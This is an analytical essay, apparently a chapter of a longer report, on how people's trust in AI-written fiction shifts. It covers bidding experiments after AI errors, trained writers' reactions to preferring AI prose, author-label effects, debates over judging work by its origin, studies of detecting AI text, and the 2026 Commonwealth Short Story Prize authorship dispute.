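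Seeing an AI tool fail more often lowers people's willingness to rely on it, but not by much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. They bid an average of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

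If people bid what the chance was worth to them and didn't mind risk, their bids imply they expected to succeed 54%, 48% and 42% of the time. The tool's record fell 40 points, from 90% to 50%, but expectations fell only 12. This resembles conservative updating, though participants also had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so.

Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on simple diagrams to do more harm than errors on complex ones, as Dreyfuss and Raux would predict. But the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, which was not a statistically significant difference. This barely contradicts Dreyfuss and Raux, because the effect they found for failures was itself small, and answers to a survey question about how useful AI is did differ as expected in the diagram experiment.

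How strange a mistake seems may matter more than how easy the task was. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot. All the answers were equally useless, but some were further from what a sensible person would say. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. A reply about where to install the seat is wrong but understandable, while a reply about baby food is bizarre.

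The parents' belief in the chatbot fell 80% more after the stranger mistakes than after the more ordinary ones. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so the strange mistakes put some parents off a useful tool. In fiction, a dead character who reappears without explanation might lower a reader's opinion of AI more than three dull chapters, even if dullness is the more common fault.

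Timing can matter too, although the rule doesn't include it. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, had 364 people watch an AI check 14 images for security risks or for content harmful to children. It made at most one mistake, which came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Trust depended on when the mistake came and how serious it was, as well as on accuracy. The researchers warn that a company could win undeserved trust by arranging for a demonstration to end well. The editor of an anthology of AI stories could do the same by putting the best story last.

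## What people revise instead of their view of AI

The calculations so far apply to a reader who treats an AI story she admires as evidence about AI. She can also treat it as evidence about herself. Suppose a writer believes that AI can't match trained writers and that she is a good judge of prose. If she then learns that she preferred an AI passage to a trained writer's, it becomes harder to hold both beliefs, and she could give up either.

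Suppose a writer thinks there is a 10% chance that AI writes as well as trained writers, and is 80% sure that her judgement is sound. If AI does write that well, or if her judgement is worthless, she will pick the AI passage about half the time. If AI is worse and her judgement is sound, she will pick it only 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, picking the AI passage once should raise her belief in AI's ability from 10% to 28% and lower her confidence in her judgement from 80% to 43%. If she had started out 98% sure of her judgement, the same choice would raise her belief in AI's ability to 48% and lower her confidence in her judgement only to 90%.

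It can therefore be reasonable to lose some faith in one's own taste after learning that one chose an AI passage. Making more choices of the same kind doesn't help much. After choosing five AI passages in a row, the first writer should have 36% confidence in AI and 29% in her own taste. She would learn more by finding out whether other blind judges chose the same passages, because people who judge at random seldom agree.

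### Four responses from the trained writers

People can respond to the news by denying that AI has the new ability, accepting that it does, or avoiding the question by appealing to something that would be true however well AI wrote. The debrief interviews contain examples of all three.

Some writers decided that they had judged by the wrong criteria, which Chakrabarty and Dhillon call criteria reframing. One said she had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that she had chosen the easier passage over a more unusual one. Another said that readers of short pieces without context sometimes respond better to whatever seems "smoother or more polished at first glance". Criteria reframing comes closest to denial, since it implies that AI won on a quality that matters less than originality, but these writers still accept that AI can produce readable, polished prose.

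The reasons that judges wrote down at the time only partly support this explanation. Lay readers did tend to praise flow and clarity, and one complained about the long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. Experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective, the imagery and what particular details revealed about a character. One expert preferred a fine-tuned imitation of Marilynne Robinson partly for the rhythm of a sentence that begins "The wind was dying, the sun was sinking". That expert doesn't seem to have been choosing the text that was easier to read. The woman who blamed readability may still have been right about her own choices.

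Under the theme of process attribution, writers contrasted how they work with how AI works. The man who had mentioned polish said that AI can "put out something that's super polished on the first attempt", while he works slowly and revises a lot. Another remark was that the writer had limited time and saw the task as paid labour, whereas the model was "literally just detecting patterns and spitting out output". Both remarks imply that the AI prose was good. The second also excuses the human prose, perhaps fairly, but that has no bearing on what AI can do. The remark about first attempts leaves out the researchers' clean-up of the fine-tuned excerpts.

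A poet reasoned that if you feed a model an immense amount of an author's writing, "it makes sense" that the model would pick up the patterns "that I then praised". Chakrabarty and Dhillon call this technical sensemaking. People who reason this way accept the model's capability and try to explain it, and their explanation is no reason to doubt that capability.

The explanation may make the result seem more obvious than it was. Chiang explained how models work in a similar way, but he expected their imitations of a single writer to be derivative. The poet's version suggests that models given more of an author's text should do better, but the companion study found almost no such relationship across its 30 authors.

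Other writers changed their account of what writing is for. The one who had found the result "deeply distressing" called writing "a way of seeing or a way of thinking" and said that AI "eliminates what writing gives you". This objection applies however well AI writes, because someone who lets it write her novel misses out on the thinking.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon group two other remarks under the same theme, redefining writing's purpose, but these don't bypass the question in the same way. The writer who had been horrified said literature should provide "emotional catharsis" and new understandings of the world. Readers get those things from a text, so an AI story might provide them too. The man who had talked about polish said creative writing needs an "element of insight where something completely new is produced". If he doubts that AI can supply this, he has accepted that it has one ability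 and set a new limit on what it can do, which later AI writing could prove wrong.

### Whether a label changes the standard

Writers who reconsider their criteria do so after learning who wrote each text, when they already know which one won. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, tested whether readers judge a passage differently when they know, or think they know, who wrote it. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They chose 30 of these from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write a version of each, giving it only Queneau's opening account and a brief style instruction.

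The 556 participants each saw five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched a named style, such as science fiction or Cockney. About a third saw no author labels, a third saw correct labels and a third saw swapped labels. Readers chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% when it was labeled as Queneau's. Swapping the labels therefore raised the AI passage's share by 13.7 percentage points compared with correct labels.

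This shift is harder to defend than a lower rating for an AI story. Readers were asked, for example, which passage sounded more like Cockney, and disapproval of AI authors is no reason to change that answer. However, a reader who couldn't decide might sensibly trust a famous author, and the labels named Queneau and his translator for one passage and GPT-4 for the other. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with more neutral labels, but only with AI models as judges, so Queneau's name could account for some of the 13.7 points.

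The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that labels cause evaluators to "invert assessment criteria", so that the same feature counts for a passage under one label and against it under another. The evidence comes from 13 AI models that judged the same pairs and explained their choices. One model, Mistral Medium 3, dismissed GPT-4's Cockney passage as "standard English with occasional slang" when it was correctly labeled, but called it "more natural and less forced" when the label credited a human.

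The human readers gave no reasons for their choices, so the experiment shows that labels change which passage people choose, but not whether people reverse their criteria as the models did. Readers clearly differed from the models on GPT-4's attempt at a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter. The letter was "e", and GPT-4 used it nine times. The models chose this passage far more often when it was labelled as human-written (23 of 36 times, compared with 11 of 38), while human readers chose it less often with that label (6 of 33, compared with 12 of 31). With so few readers, their result could be chance, but they showed no sign of excusing a supposed human author for breaking a clear rule.

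If people do shift their criteria as soon as they see an AI label, they could read a lot of strong AI prose without ever being surprised by it. This is harder when they see the label only after choosing.

### The "AI effect"

People may also respond to AI's progress by changing their idea of what makes us human. The psychologists Santoro and Monin tested this with 5,111 participants in five studies published in 2023. They distinguished attributes that people think AI shares with humans, such as using logic or language, from attributes people see as distinctively human, such as having a personality.

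In the main test, as Stanford Graduate School of Business describes it, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of 20 attributes was to being human. Those who read about AI rated distinctively human attributes, including morality and relationships, as more essential than the other group did. Santoro and Monin call this the AI effect.

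This resembles how the writers began to stress thinking and insight after AI had matched them on style. The effect probably depends on accepting that AI has advanced, since someone who didn't believe the article would have had little reason to change their idea of human nature.

The experiments are only indirect evidence about fiction. Participants read about AI, not anything written by it, and the main test compared two groups rather than tracking whether individuals changed their minds. The test also doesn't show that people came to care less about language or logic. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers ask whether people will get used to AI's advances or keep finding new ways to set humans apart. Repeating the experiment now would help answer that, since people have lived with chatbots for several more years.

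### OpenAI's story about grief

On March 11, 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted a story by an unreleased model. He had asked for a "metafictional literary short story about AI and grief", and the result was 1,184 words long (The Daily Dot, 2025). (Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to the fact that it is made up.) The narrator is an AI that a woman called Mila gradually stops visiting. Near the end, the narrator imagines itself as "a machine-shaped hand learning to mimic the emptiness of goodbye" (text reproduced in Zvi, *They Took MY Job?*).

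Altman said the story was the first piece of AI writing that had "really struck" him. That reads like a capability reassessment, though he was also announcing a product. Novelists disagreed about the story. The Express Tribune's *Will AI conquer literature?* (2025) reports that Kamila Shamsie admitted to enjoying it and that Jeanette Winterson called it "beautiful and moving". Dave Eggers harshly criticised it, according to eWeek.

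Some critics who disliked the story still acknowledged its skill. Max Read, quoted in Mathew Ingram's collection of reactions, found it "technically proficient but ultimately unimaginative". The Spectator Australia's *AI will never write good fiction* (2025) conceded that it had enough "surface sheen to dazzle the unwary". The word "unwary" also suggests that readers liked the story because they weren't careful enough, which is criteria reframing applied to other people.

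Ingram also quotes Rachel Kiley, who wrote that the best AI will ever manage is something wearing "the patchwork skin of real art, good or bad". Because she adds "good or bad", no story, however good, could count against her view. She may have a reason for holding it, but it is no longer a belief about what AI can write.

Winterson (2025) accepts that AI can write well but changes what she compares it with. In *A writer's viewpoint OpenAI's short story is beautiful*, she writes that she thinks of AI as "alternative intelligence". On that view, AI doesn't have to pass for a human author, so she can admire a story partly because its narrator isn't a person.

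We can learn less about belief from these reactions than from the trained writers' interviews, because everyone knew from the start that AI had written the story and nobody had to reconcile an earlier blind judgement with that fact. Dan Holloway, the news editor of a group for self-publishing authors, found the story moving and said that if he had to name a human author for it, he would choose Milan Kundera. Other readers might have said the same if they had read it in a magazine, or might have disliked it just as much. The subject also suited an AI author, because a detached tone can fit a story in which a machine describes its own inability to grieve. A reader who was moved by that still didn't know whether the model could write convincingly about a grieving person.

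### "Generation is not imagination"

*Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, deliberately published an AI-written story in its autumn 2026 issue about AI in fiction. The guest editors were Daniela Rus, a computer scientist at MIT, and Joanna Scott, a novelist. In their introduction, they grant that AI can imitate voice, structure, emotion and "even surprise", but they write that "generation is not imagination" (quoted in D'Ammassa, 2026, *Galaxy-brain ass-backward literary quackery*).

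The editors accept that AI has a long list of abilities but still distinguish it from human authors by "imagination", which could mean two things in their sentence. If it refers to what goes on in an author's mind, their claim isn't about anything AI can do on the page. If it refers to something readers can find in a story, they are denying that AI has a capability, and they would need to say what an imaginative AI story would look like. They also wrote that readers would decide whether the AI story had "intriguing merits of its own", which suggests they thought readers could settle at least part of the question from the text.

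In the story, "The Last Hours", an artificial narrator imagines the final hours of the mathematician Alan Turing. Felapton (2026), in *GenAI is like a magnet for poor decision-making*, quotes the editors' record of how they made it. They got a first draft from an AI platform at MIT by giving it a question they had also sent to the human contributors. A second system added material about Turing from an essay by David Leavitt. The editors then had the chatbot Claude revise the story several times, telling it to remove clichés, change the narrator, restore lost passages and add a scene about E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops".

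The story is poor evidence of what AI can do alone because it involved so much human direction. D'Ammassa, who thought the story was "dross", argues that the editors used the programs as tools and that calling AI a "participant" in culture is misleading. A reader who admired the story could make the same argument and credit the editors with its quality.

The editors also weakened their experiment by attributing the story to "Bridget Voss", an invented writer whose biography listed publications in *Clarkesworld*, *Strange Horizons* and *The Dark*. The issue disclosed that AI had written the story, but Voss had her own author page, where someone could read the false biography without seeing the disclosure. *Clarkesworld* objected publicly.

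Felapton thinks that without the false biography, the AI story would still have angered some people but "may have shifted some people's beliefs". Because of the biography, readers who had been ready to ask whether the story was good could instead conclude that the editors had behaved badly, which was fair but didn't concern AI's ability to write.

### Whether origin should count

Much of the resistance to AI fiction rests on the view that a work's origin is part of what we judge. The novelist Michel (2026) defends this view in *Of Course It's Fair to Judge AI Outputs Differently than Human Art*, a reply to people who say that only the words on the page should count.

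Michel argues that hardly anyone judges art this way. We think less of a memoir if we learn the author made it up, and of a novel if we learn the author plagiarised it. Someone impressed by a photorealistic painting will be less impressed on learning that it is a photograph. Originality also depends on facts outside the text. If two equally good fantasy novels tell much the same story, it matters that one inspired Tolkien and the other copied him.

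He also answers the objection that you can't turn against a work you liked before you knew its source. He argues that we revise our opinion of an athlete when journalists discover cheating, and that we can change our minds about a dish if its ingredients differ from those on the menu. He says readers who pay $15 to $30 for a book expect its named author to have written it, and he compares authors who hide their use of AI to dishonest restaurants and clothing brands.

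The opposing view has a long history in literary criticism. William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued against appealing to an author's intentions in "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), and Roland Barthes made a related argument in "The Death of the Author" two decades later. If a poem's meaning doesn't depend on what its author intended, it seems a weak objection to an AI poem that no author intended anything by it. Neither essay was about AI, though, and a critic can ignore an author's intentions when interpreting a poem but still care whether somebody wrote it.

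Aaron Santos writes in *Rules for Hating AI Art* that when people said they would never watch a video channel that used AI art, he wondered, "How would you know if they did?" He thinks that if viewers can't see the difference, they aren't objecting to how the work looks. Santos accepts that people may dislike AI art for being lazy, deceptive or unoriginal, but wants them to apply the same standards to every medium.

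Chakrabarty and Dhillon ask why AI should face a different standard when writers have always borrowed from one another, as V. S. Naipaul did when he tried early on to write like P. G. Wodehouse. They answer mainly by pointing to scale. One model can imitate thousands of authors in seconds, without the long apprenticeship through which human imitators usually develop their own voice. This is a reason to worry about AI's effect on literature, and the worry grows as the imitations improve.

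Michel is right that a work's origin can properly change how much we value it, and his examples are hard to answer for anyone who thinks only the text should count. But they don't show that origin changes what is on the page. Learning that a supposed painting is a photograph lowers our opinion of the supposed painter, but not of how well a camera records a face. Similarly, a reader who learns that AI wrote a funny passage can admire it less as an achievement, but she has no reason to decide that it wasn't funny. And because AI wrote the passage, it is useful evidence of what AI can do.

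Michel seems to agree, since he says the quality of AI art is "largely irrelevant" to his feelings about it. He would rather spend his limited time on human books.

Value and capability are sometimes hard to separate. If irony requires someone who means the opposite of what they say, then AI can produce only text that reads as ironic. In that case, the trained writer who credited AI with understanding irony claimed too much, though she was still right that AI could make her laugh.

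Literary institutions often judge writing by its origin. In the dispute over the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, the organisers asked writers for drafts, outlines and other evidence of their process. McLennan (2026) observed in *It's Getting Expensive to Prove You're a Human Artist* that the organisers seemed to care more about how the stories were made than about which was best, and allowed that this might be important.

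### Moving the goalposts

Critics often accuse people of moving the goalposts when they change their view of what makes writing valuable after AI writes well. In the critics' account, these people said AI would never do something, saw it done, and then said it had never mattered.

A simple test is whether the person stated the criterion before or after seeing the result. Chiang's argument about intention passes, because he made it before Altman posted his story and before the trained writers' study appeared. Someone who already held that view hasn't changed their criterion by repeating it when a good AI story appears. But Chiang can't use that argument to defend his separate prediction that AI prose would be bland or derivative.

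Michel also put his criterion on record in December 2026, when he wrote that AI art is mostly bad, that it will probably get "better", and that this won't change his mind. If critics love an AI novel in 2028 and he still refuses to read it, it would be unfair to accuse him of changing his criterion.

The test is inconclusive for the trained writers. They described writing as a way of thinking, or as a source of new insight, only after they learned that AI had beaten them on style. They may have believed this for years. Researchers could have found out by asking them before the contest what they valued in writing and what they thought AI couldn't do.

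A criterion adopted after seeing strong AI work isn't always a bad one. A writer who treated polish as a sign of talent may discover, when AI produces it in seconds, that it was never a very good sign. She can reasonably stop relying on it, provided she does so for human writing too. Some of the human stories she has admired should then fall in her opinion. If only the AI stories fall, she is probably protecting her old belief about AI.

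It is also fair to set a harder test once AI has passed an easier one. A sceptic who used to say that AI couldn't write a good paragraph can now say that it can't write a good novel, as long as she admits that the paragraph was good.

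## Trust and judgement afterwards

A sceptic who admits that AI wrote a good paragraph now trusts AI's ability more. The experience may also make her trust herself less as a judge of prose, suspect that some authors don't write their own books, and doubt that publishers would notice. A survey question about whether people "trust AI writing" would mix these changes together.

### What the trained writers came to doubt

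As the trained writers' opinion of AI rose, some of them lost confidence in themselves. Chakrabarty and Dhillon call one of their themes the erosion of aesthetic confidence, though most of the remarks under it are about recognising AI text rather than judging quality. The woman who had been surprised by AI's irony often edits high-school essays and thought of herself as "pretty good at identifying AI-generated essays", but she found the fine-tuned excerpts "surprising and frightening". The man who had talked about polish thought he could still recognise generic AI output, but said these excerpts were nothing like it.

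Another writer felt that she would have to "run all my students' things through AI checkers now". A checker would probably not have helped with the excerpts that alarmed the writers most, which came from fine-tuned models. Pangram flagged only 3% of those. It would catch ordinary chatbot prose, which is presumably what most students who cheat hand in, but the experiment gave no evidence that she had become worse at spotting that herself.

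The researchers asked the writers which excerpt was better or closer in style, but never tested whether they could spot AI. A reader can prefer a passage while correctly suspecting that a machine wrote it. The writers still felt that they had failed a test. One said "you want to always be picking the person", and was more disappointed when she chose AI than when other judges did.

Some writers doubted their own talent, which Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe as an identity crisis around expertise. One man went back to his work looking for something AI couldn't mimic and wondered, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" A woman who had felt confident about her imitation of Roxane Gay now had "doubts about my own grasp over language" and planned to pay closer attention to her sentences.

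These doubts may have gone further than the results justified. Each writer saw ten verdicts, all selected because a judge had preferred AI's work to the writer's own, so the verdicts are very weak evidence of how good the writer is.

Trust in authors fell too. The man who had called the result "deeply distressing" was now "more paranoid as a reader, more suspicious". He expected AI to make people less willing to pick up a book at random, especially one by a new author. This follows naturally from a higher opinion of AI. A reader who believes that AI writes badly can take a good page as evidence that a person wrote it. Once she believes that AI can write well, she has to rely on what she knows about the author instead, and a new author has no reputation for her to rely on.

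Several writers had little faith in publishers either. One called publishing "such a disaster" that she wasn't convinced it would regulate AI well, and another thought that one or two houses might "quietly" use highly refined models. Others were more hopeful. One woman expected undisclosed AI use to become taboo, like plagiarism, and one man doubted that anyone wanted a novel with no author's name on it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed each writer only once, so it isn't clear how long these feelings lasted.

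### When an AI label makes people more confident

Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, found that content supposedly made by AI can make people more confident in their own ability. They ran 11 experiments with 6,801 participants. In a typical one, 400 people saw the same piece of creative work. The researchers told half that AI had made it and half that another survey participant had. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believed they could have done better.

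The table gives the average ratings from the seven main experiments. The last two rows come from the same experiment.

| What people saw | Confidence, AI label | Confidence, human label | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joke | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| A drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| A poem | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| A short story | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 |
| A cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 | 0.45 |
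| A good or bad caption | 3.61 | 3.19 | 0.24 |
| The same short story | 5.36 | 4.37 | 0.62 |
| A factual paragraph | 3.05 | 3.03 | about 0 |

The effect was largest for the short story, where someone from the AI group would be more confident than someone from the human group about 68 times in 100. The poem was a little-known one by Robert Frost, but people were still more confident they could beat it if they believed AI wrote it.

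The label also affected people's confidence in their own writing. After reading the story, 23.5% of the AI group said they would write one of their own, compared with 14.5% of the human group. In one caption experiment, participants wrote their own captions, and those in the AI group found theirs funnier, but three raters who didn't know which group each caption came from saw no difference.

The answer to "Could you have done better?" depends partly on how people rate the work, so someone who only marked a story down for its AI label would seem to have gained confidence. Marking down the AI's work can't explain why people found their own captions funnier. Reich and Teeny also report the same effect in supplementary studies that asked about ability without a comparison.

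The effect depended on a low opinion of AI. On the same seven-point scale, participants rated the story's supposed AI author 2.80 for writing ability and its supposed human author 3.56. For the factual paragraph, the ratings were almost equal, at 5.04 and 5.19, and the label made no difference to confidence. Reich and Teeny explain this through social comparison, the habit of judging our own ability against other people's. In their account, people who think AI is a poor storyteller feel more capable when they compare themselves with it.

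### Why the two findings can both be true

Before they judged the work, Reich and Teeny's participants believed they knew who had made it. They expected little of AI, and nobody told them afterwards that they had been wrong. The trained writers read the excerpts without labels, admired some, and only then learned that AI had written them.

Suppose a writer rates her own storytelling at 6 out of 10 and AI's at 3. When she reads a story labeled as AI-written, she feels encouraged because she thinks she is the better storyteller. Then she learns that AI wrote prose she has been admiring, and she raises its score to 7. The next story with an AI label should discourage her, because she now thinks AI is better than she is.

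Two of the supplementary experiments support part of this account. Reich and Teeny described the author, whether AI or human, as having more or less emotional depth in one experiment, and as more or less authentic in the other. People were less confident in their own ability when the description was more impressive, but the AI label still raised their confidence overall. Learning afterwards that AI wrote a piece might do more than a flattering description, because the reader has already praised the writing.

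The quality of the work also affects confidence. In the experiment with good and bad captions, participants saw a picture of a mouse pointing a revolver at a cat. Some saw the caption "Back up, cat", and others saw "I have 9 lives. You have 6 bullets. Do the math, mouse." The better caption lowered confidence by 1.4 points, more than three times the 0.42 points that the AI label added. The trained writers read strong prose with no AI label to soften the comparison, so they could be expected to feel worse even before the reveal.

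The writers also had more at stake than the survey participants. They had spent years learning to do what AI had just done, whereas few survey participants write jokes for a living. To test how much the reveal itself matters, researchers could repeat the story experiment with people who had just learned that they preferred AI prose. If the account above is right, the AI label should no longer raise their confidence. The original results may also be becoming outdated, since Reich and Teeny collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025. In the poem experiment, though, people who were more familiar with AI showed no clear difference in confidence.

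### How disclosure changes readers' view of a writer

Readers whose opinion of AI improves may think less of the person who used it. In the before-and-after experiment by Nakano and colleagues, the share of the text supposedly written by AI ranged from 0 to 100%. The larger the share, the more readers lowered their opinion of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, and the more their interest in further contact with the author fell.

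Writers of letters and emails lost more trust than writers of factual descriptions, and many readers thought AI should not be used for apologies. Writers of imaginative pieces lost less credit for competence than writers of factual descriptions. According to the paper's discussion, AI use even "boosted perceived competence" in persuasive and personal writing. But the figures behind this claim compare those kinds of writing with factual descriptions, whose writers lost a good deal of credit, so they seem to show a smaller fall rather than a rise.

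One reader's opinions of AI and of the writer diverged after the reader was told that AI had written half of a factual text. The reader was "surprised by how intelligent the AI was" and thought differently of the writer as a result. Of 929 substantive comments, 69 expressed surprise, interest or admiration at what AI could do. These commenters reported more skill with AI than average, which Nakano and colleagues take as a sign that AI still exceeds the expectations of fairly experienced users.

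Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of authors who used it. Other readers thought the authors were lazy, or doubted that they had checked the facts. In another 132 comments, readers complained of a mechanical or unnatural style. Some of them may have noticed the style only once they had a reason to look for it.

By contrast, some readers thought more of the author when the researchers told them that AI had written none of the text. One now found the author "very intelligent, capable, and sincere", although AI had written that text too.

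In this experiment, the researchers disclosed the AI use, and the author was fictitious. An author who admits to using AI might keep more trust than one who gets caught. However, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites 13 earlier experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, even among people who already suspected it.

### Whether people can recognise AI prose

The trained writers were right to lose some confidence if they had overrated their ability. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that inexperienced readers overrate it. They gave nine people 60 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half from American newspapers and magazines and half by GPT-4o, and asked who had written each.

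Four of the nine rarely or never used AI for writing. They identified 57% of the AI articles but also wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they did little better than guessing. The other five, who often used AI for writing, identified 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. Yet the two groups were almost equally confident, at 4.03 and 4.39 out of 5, so someone in the weaker group would judge their own ability more accurately if they became less confident.

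The five skilled readers then judged another 240 articles. The AI articles included some by other models, some that a program had paraphrased, and some that a model had written to avoid the giveaways the readers had listed. Across all 300 articles, the readers' majority vote was wrong about one.

The researchers chose these readers for their skill at detection as well as their frequent use of ChatGPT, although the paper's title suggests that frequent use is enough. They found one such reader in a pilot study, then tested ten more people who often used AI and had experience editing its text. Only four of the ten passed. One of the study's four weak detectors also used chatbots every day, though not for writing.

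Individuals were less reliable than the group. One of the five readers caught only five of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-Pro, and none of the 30 that o1-Pro had written to avoid detection, because this reader took its contractions and slang as signs of a human. Another mistook nine of 30 human articles for AI writing in one round. Teachers marking essays and editors reading submissions usually don't have a panel of five.

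The skilled readers relied most on vocabulary, mentioned in 53% of their explanations, and sentence patterns, mentioned in 36%. They knew which words AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the weak detectors suspected any fancy word. This knowledge may help less with prose from fine-tuned models, since training on one author's books replaces a chatbot's habits with that author's. Russell and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models. *StoryScope* (2026) points to human writing partly edited by AI as another hard case.

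Newer work mostly finds that people are bad at telling AI text from human text. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news articles from 1,054 people, who couldn't reliably tell the two apart, even when the AI text came from small models that anyone can download. People who claimed expertise in the subject did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.35). The researchers also report that accuracy drops after about 30 articles, but participants judged only about two each on average, so very few can have read that many.

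*LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises several earlier tests. In one, peer reviewers did no better than chance with research abstracts from their own field. In another, even experts and the best detection software did only slightly better than chance, and professional-level text was especially difficult. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Russell and colleagues unless knowing a subject and knowing AI's habits are quite different skills. The way the text is chosen may also matter. In Köbis and Mossink's poetry study, readers' success depended on whether a person had picked the AI's best poems or the researchers had used random ones.

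The trained writers therefore had good reason to doubt that they could recognise fine-tuned prose, but less reason to think an ordinary chatbot essay would now fool them, especially if they had been reading such essays for years.

### Suspicion without proof

Readers can suspect AI writing even when they can't reliably recognise it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* analyses 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestsellers, nearly all non-fiction, from early 2026. Only 4.4% voiced a suspicion that AI had written the book. The figure was 35.1% for books about generative AI and no more than 5.7% in any other category. If many readers had become as suspicious as the writer who called himself paranoid, few said so in these reviews.

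Some of these suspicions are much better founded than others. Some reviewers use "AI-generated" as little more than an insult for shallow or formulaic writing, which reflects their opinion of AI prose. In other cases, several reviewers independently cite evidence about the same book, such as an author who doesn't seem to exist or leftover chatbot responses, which are a good indication of who wrote it.

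Readers of self-published fiction do have some reason for caution. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also describes research by Chakrabarty and others that ran detection software on 14,419 self-published genre novels. Books with substantial AI text, none of which disclosed it, were selling well and taking top positions from books without it. This is stronger evidence than a reader's hunch, though it depends on the software being accurate.

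### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The most prominent dispute of 2026 was over suspected AI use that was never proved. In May, *Granta* published "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a Trinidadian writer who had won the Caribbean regional award in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The story follows a man after he tries and fails to kill his wife (Kejera, 2026, *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*). Readers online soon pointed to stylistic features they associated with AI.

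Detection software gave contradictory results. According to The Independent's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*, Pangram classified the story as AI-generated, another tool classified it as entirely human, and QuillBot gave a zero likelihood of machine authorship. Pangram flagged a list of three smells, "damp earth, woodsmoke and the sour tang of fermenting cocoa", and words such as "stubborn". AI overuses lists of three, but so do many people, who wrote them long before chatbots existed. *Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing, also asked Claude, which concluded that a human had almost certainly not written the story unaided.

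Someone also ran the earlier winning stories through Pangram. Kejera reports that it found at least some AI use in Nazir's story and in stories by two other writers. How suspicious this is depends on how often Pangram wrongly flags human writing. In Russell and colleagues' tests, it flagged three of 150 human articles. The prize has had about 75 regional winners, five a year since 2012. If humans wrote all 75 stories, Pangram would flag three or more of them about one time in five at the error rate in those tests. If its error rate were one in 10,000, three false alarms would be almost impossible. Kejera objects that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English, which would make false alarms more likely in a competition like this one.

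According to a summary of Creamer and Down's report, *AI authorship allegations cast doubt on Commonwealth short story prize winner*, Rausing acknowledged that the judges might have given a prize to an AI-generated story and said that the truth might never be known. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month looking for better evidence than style. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, its director-general, Farook (2026), wrote that the foundation had interviewed all the regional winners about how they worked and examined their drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. It did not use AI detectors, because of concerns about consent and artistic ownership. The foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories".

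Nazir won the overall prize on June 30 (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). He has said the story grew out of his childhood observations of families affected by alcohol (Commonwealth Foundation, *Revisit the 2026 prize*).

The foundation had an interest in clearing its own winners, and a determined cheat could fake a set of drafts. Even so, drafts and interviews are evidence of how the story was written, whereas the accusers relied on how it sounded and on programs that gave conflicting results. From what is publicly known, the accusation is still a suspicion, and the only full review rejected it.

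*Granta* ended its partnership with the prize after the dispute, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). Farook said the foundation was "confident in the discernment of our judges". But the foundation also accepted that it needed better ways to verify originality, and began discussing with other organisations how AI checkers should be used. It has postponed the 2027 prize until January to review its rules (the Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize*).

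The accusation may also have changed what people believed about AI. The judges had chosen Nazir's story from more than 7,800 entries, so anyone who thought AI had written it had a strong reason to think better of AI's fiction. When the foundation cleared him, that reason largely disappeared, and those readers should have mostly returned to their earlier belief. But some may not have heard the outcome or accepted it.

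### Other literary prizes

In November 2026, the Caine Prize, for short fiction by African writers, confirmed Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as its winner after a similar review. Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026) reports that the review found "no evidence" of generative AI use. That finding doesn't prove that a person wrote every word, but a writer can hardly be expected to prove that. Two cases don't establish a pattern, though both involve writers from regions where Kejera's worry about biased detectors applies.

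The Hoshi Shinichi award, a Japanese prize for very short science fiction, accepts entries written with AI. Allowing AI gives entrants less reason to hide it, and an entrant's admission is much better evidence of AI use than a detector's result, since few people would falsely say they used it. Some entrants may still keep quiet because they expect judges to think less of a story that AI helped to write.
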